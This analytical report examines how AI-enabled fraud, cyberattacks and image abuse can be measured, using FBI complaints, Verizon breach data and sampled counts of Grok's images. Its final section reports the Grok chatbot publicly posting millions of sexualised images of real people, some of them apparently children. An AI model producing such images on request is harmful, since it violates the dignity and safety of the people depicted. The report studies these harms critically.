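Victims can report fraud that AI companies fail to detect, but they often can't tell whether the fraudster used AI. The FBI collects Americans' complaints about internet crime, and its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, about 4,400 of some 73,000 complaints about investment fraud mentioned AI. Those 4,400 complaints accounted for $632 million of the $8.65 billion in reported investment fraud losses.

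The 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI are 6% of the total, and the true share is probably much higher. About 62,000 of all the complaints, or 85%, concerned cryptocurrency scams in which the fraudster spends weeks or months gaining the victim's trust. The FBI associates this type of scam with AI-generated images, video and voices. If every such scam used them, AI would have played a part in 14 times as many complaints as mentioned it.

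Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a consumer organisation. At that rate, 4,400 to 62,000 complaints would represent about 90,000 to 1.3 million victims. But the average investment fraud complaint in 2025 involved a loss of about $118,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $50. If 20% complained, the range would be 22,000 to 310,000 victims.

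Fraudsters can also intercept complaints. OpenAI banned a group that offered to recover money that people had lost to scams. A website linked to the group imitated the FBI's complaint centre, and its "file a complaint" button led to the scammers' Telegram account. Some victims may therefore believe they have reported the crime to the FBI when they have not.

Mengesha and colleagues used these figures to ask whether scams with deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices) had become more or less dangerous for each American exposed to them. Complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025. The FBI had no count of complaints mentioning AI for 2024, so the researchers could not calculate a trend for deepfake scams alone. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but their software estimated that the 21 entries represented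 between 23 and 970,166 victims.

Mengesha and colleagues had even less evidence about exposure. The right denominator is the number of attempted scams, including those the target ignored. Security companies report steep rises, such as four times as many deepfakes detected in 2024 as in 2023, but these figures cover the whole world and depend on how hard the companies looked. They thought attempts had probably grown faster than losses, which would make each attempt less likely to succeed than before, but they did not trust this guess enough to classify the trend.

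Voice-clone fraud, in which a caller imitates a relative or a colleague, was slightly easier to classify. Mengesha and colleagues could do so only by using a broad population at risk as the denominator, a choice they call rather weak. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, and the number who lose money to cloned voices rises from 10,000 to 15,000 from one year to the next. The rate per adult rises by 50%. But if fraudsters called one million people in the first year and three million in the second, the rate per person called halves, from 1% to 0.5%. Because the adult population hardly changes from year to year, the rate per adult follows the number of victims and doesn't show any change in how well people resist the fraud.

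### What investigators can prove

Companies that investigate break-ins see the damage, but they rarely see the attacker's computer. Sophos, which has more than 625,000 customers, calls proof of AI use "operationally difficult" and says the records of an attack often show no trace of it. In May 2026 it found a hacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products. Sophos could establish this only because the hacker had left the whole system on a device its investigators could examine. It found no sign of AI inside the finished malware, so a victim with only the malware would have had no reason to suspect AI.

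Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. It sells protection against such attacks, but its reasoning is sound as long as the proven cases are genuine. The number of unproven cases is unknown. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 attacks and prove AI use in 10. The true number would be 50 if proof survives in 20% of AI-assisted attacks, and all 1,000 if it survives in 1%.

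Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and take research for misuse. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It later emerged that the software was most likely an academic experiment.

Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial companies suffered data breaches through AI-enabled cyberattacks. They found Verizon's figures for two years, each ending in October.

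| Breaches at financial companies | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with at least 1,000 employees | 117 | 50 |
| Companies of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| Whole sector | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches at companies known to be large fell by more than half, while breaches in the whole sector rose by 40%. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Other breaches were at companies of unknown size. If more than about 27% of these were at large companies in both years, the total for large companies rose.

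Verizon's data on large financial companies leave out almost all failed attacks. Successful breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second, because large companies usually deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators when someone has stolen data. An analyst who used recorded incidents as the denominator would greatly overestimate how often attacks succeed.

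No source recorded which breaches involved AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now do. The assumption may be right, since they counted any use of AI by the attacker, but it means their numerator would count cyberattacks in general. They had no usable trend in either breaches or attempts, so they left the question unclassified.

The investigators' accounts draw partly on the AI companies' own. For example, Anthropic disclosed the case that Sophos considers closest to a fully autonomous attack, in November 2025. Linking banned accounts to investigated break-ins could allow a real comparison and even a capture–recapture estimate, but the estimate would be too low because the most careful attackers would be missing from both lists.

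### Sexualised images made with Grok

Outsiders can estimate misuse much better when the results are public. When users of X asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, it posted the results as public replies, so anyone who could collect its posts could sample them. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to figures that The New York Times obtained from the analytics company Tweet Binder.

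At least three organisations sampled the images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts behind the estimate in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The third sample is from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, before the surge ended.

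| Organisation | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including in underwear or swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |

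heise online's *Analyses* calls the first two estimates independent. They are independent in some respects. The organisations examined separate samples and made their own decisions about what to count. The newspaper used two AI models, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and its journalists checked a selection by hand. The center also relied on AI-assisted analysis, so both could share a tendency to mistake an ordinary beach photograph for a sexualised one.

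The estimates agree less closely than they appear to in headlines. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If the same was true of the center's sexualised images, about 53% of its sample were sexualised images of women, 12 percentage points more than the newspaper's 41%. The newspaper's deliberately cautious method probably explains much of the gap. AI Forensics' own figures imply that 43% of images showed women in minimal clothing. That is close to the newspaper's figure, but some of the agreement may be luck because the definitions and dates differ.

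Despite these differences, the samples are strong evidence that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in under two weeks. The total would fall below one million only if the newspaper's models were wrong about nearly half of the images they labelled as sexualised, or if Tweet Binder overcounted Grok's posts on a similar scale. The center's total of 4.6 million posts over 11 days fits Tweet Binder's count, but is weaker confirmation if both came from the same data.

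The figure for children is much less certain. The center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. If the analysis had wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. Yet Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and puts the images in a more severe category than the center did.

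The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, repeats the figure of 3 million and describes all the images as non-consensual, which the center had not established. Neither Vergnolle's article nor the monitor's entry adds a new measurement, so an analyst should not count either as further support for the center's estimate.

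Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. The center's estimate works out much higher, at 190 a minute. Copyleaks was looking at the first day of the surge and counted only the images in the stream it observed that it judged non-consensual. Nobody can scale its figure up to a total without knowing what share of Grok's posts that stream contained.

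These counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, but users could also make images privately in Grok's app and on its website. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes images on a dark web forum, including topless pictures of girls, that users said they had made with Grok. These images appear to be more extreme than those reported on X. The people with the most to hide probably avoided the public replies, so the samples may understate both the amount and the severity of the misuse.

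X's response made public samples less informative. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. The New York Times found that these limits did not apply to the private tools, the app and the website. A researcher still sampling X would have seen the fall but not how many users had moved to those tools.

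Outside researchers also need access to the posts. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Elon Musk, whose company owns X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the center published its Grok estimate.
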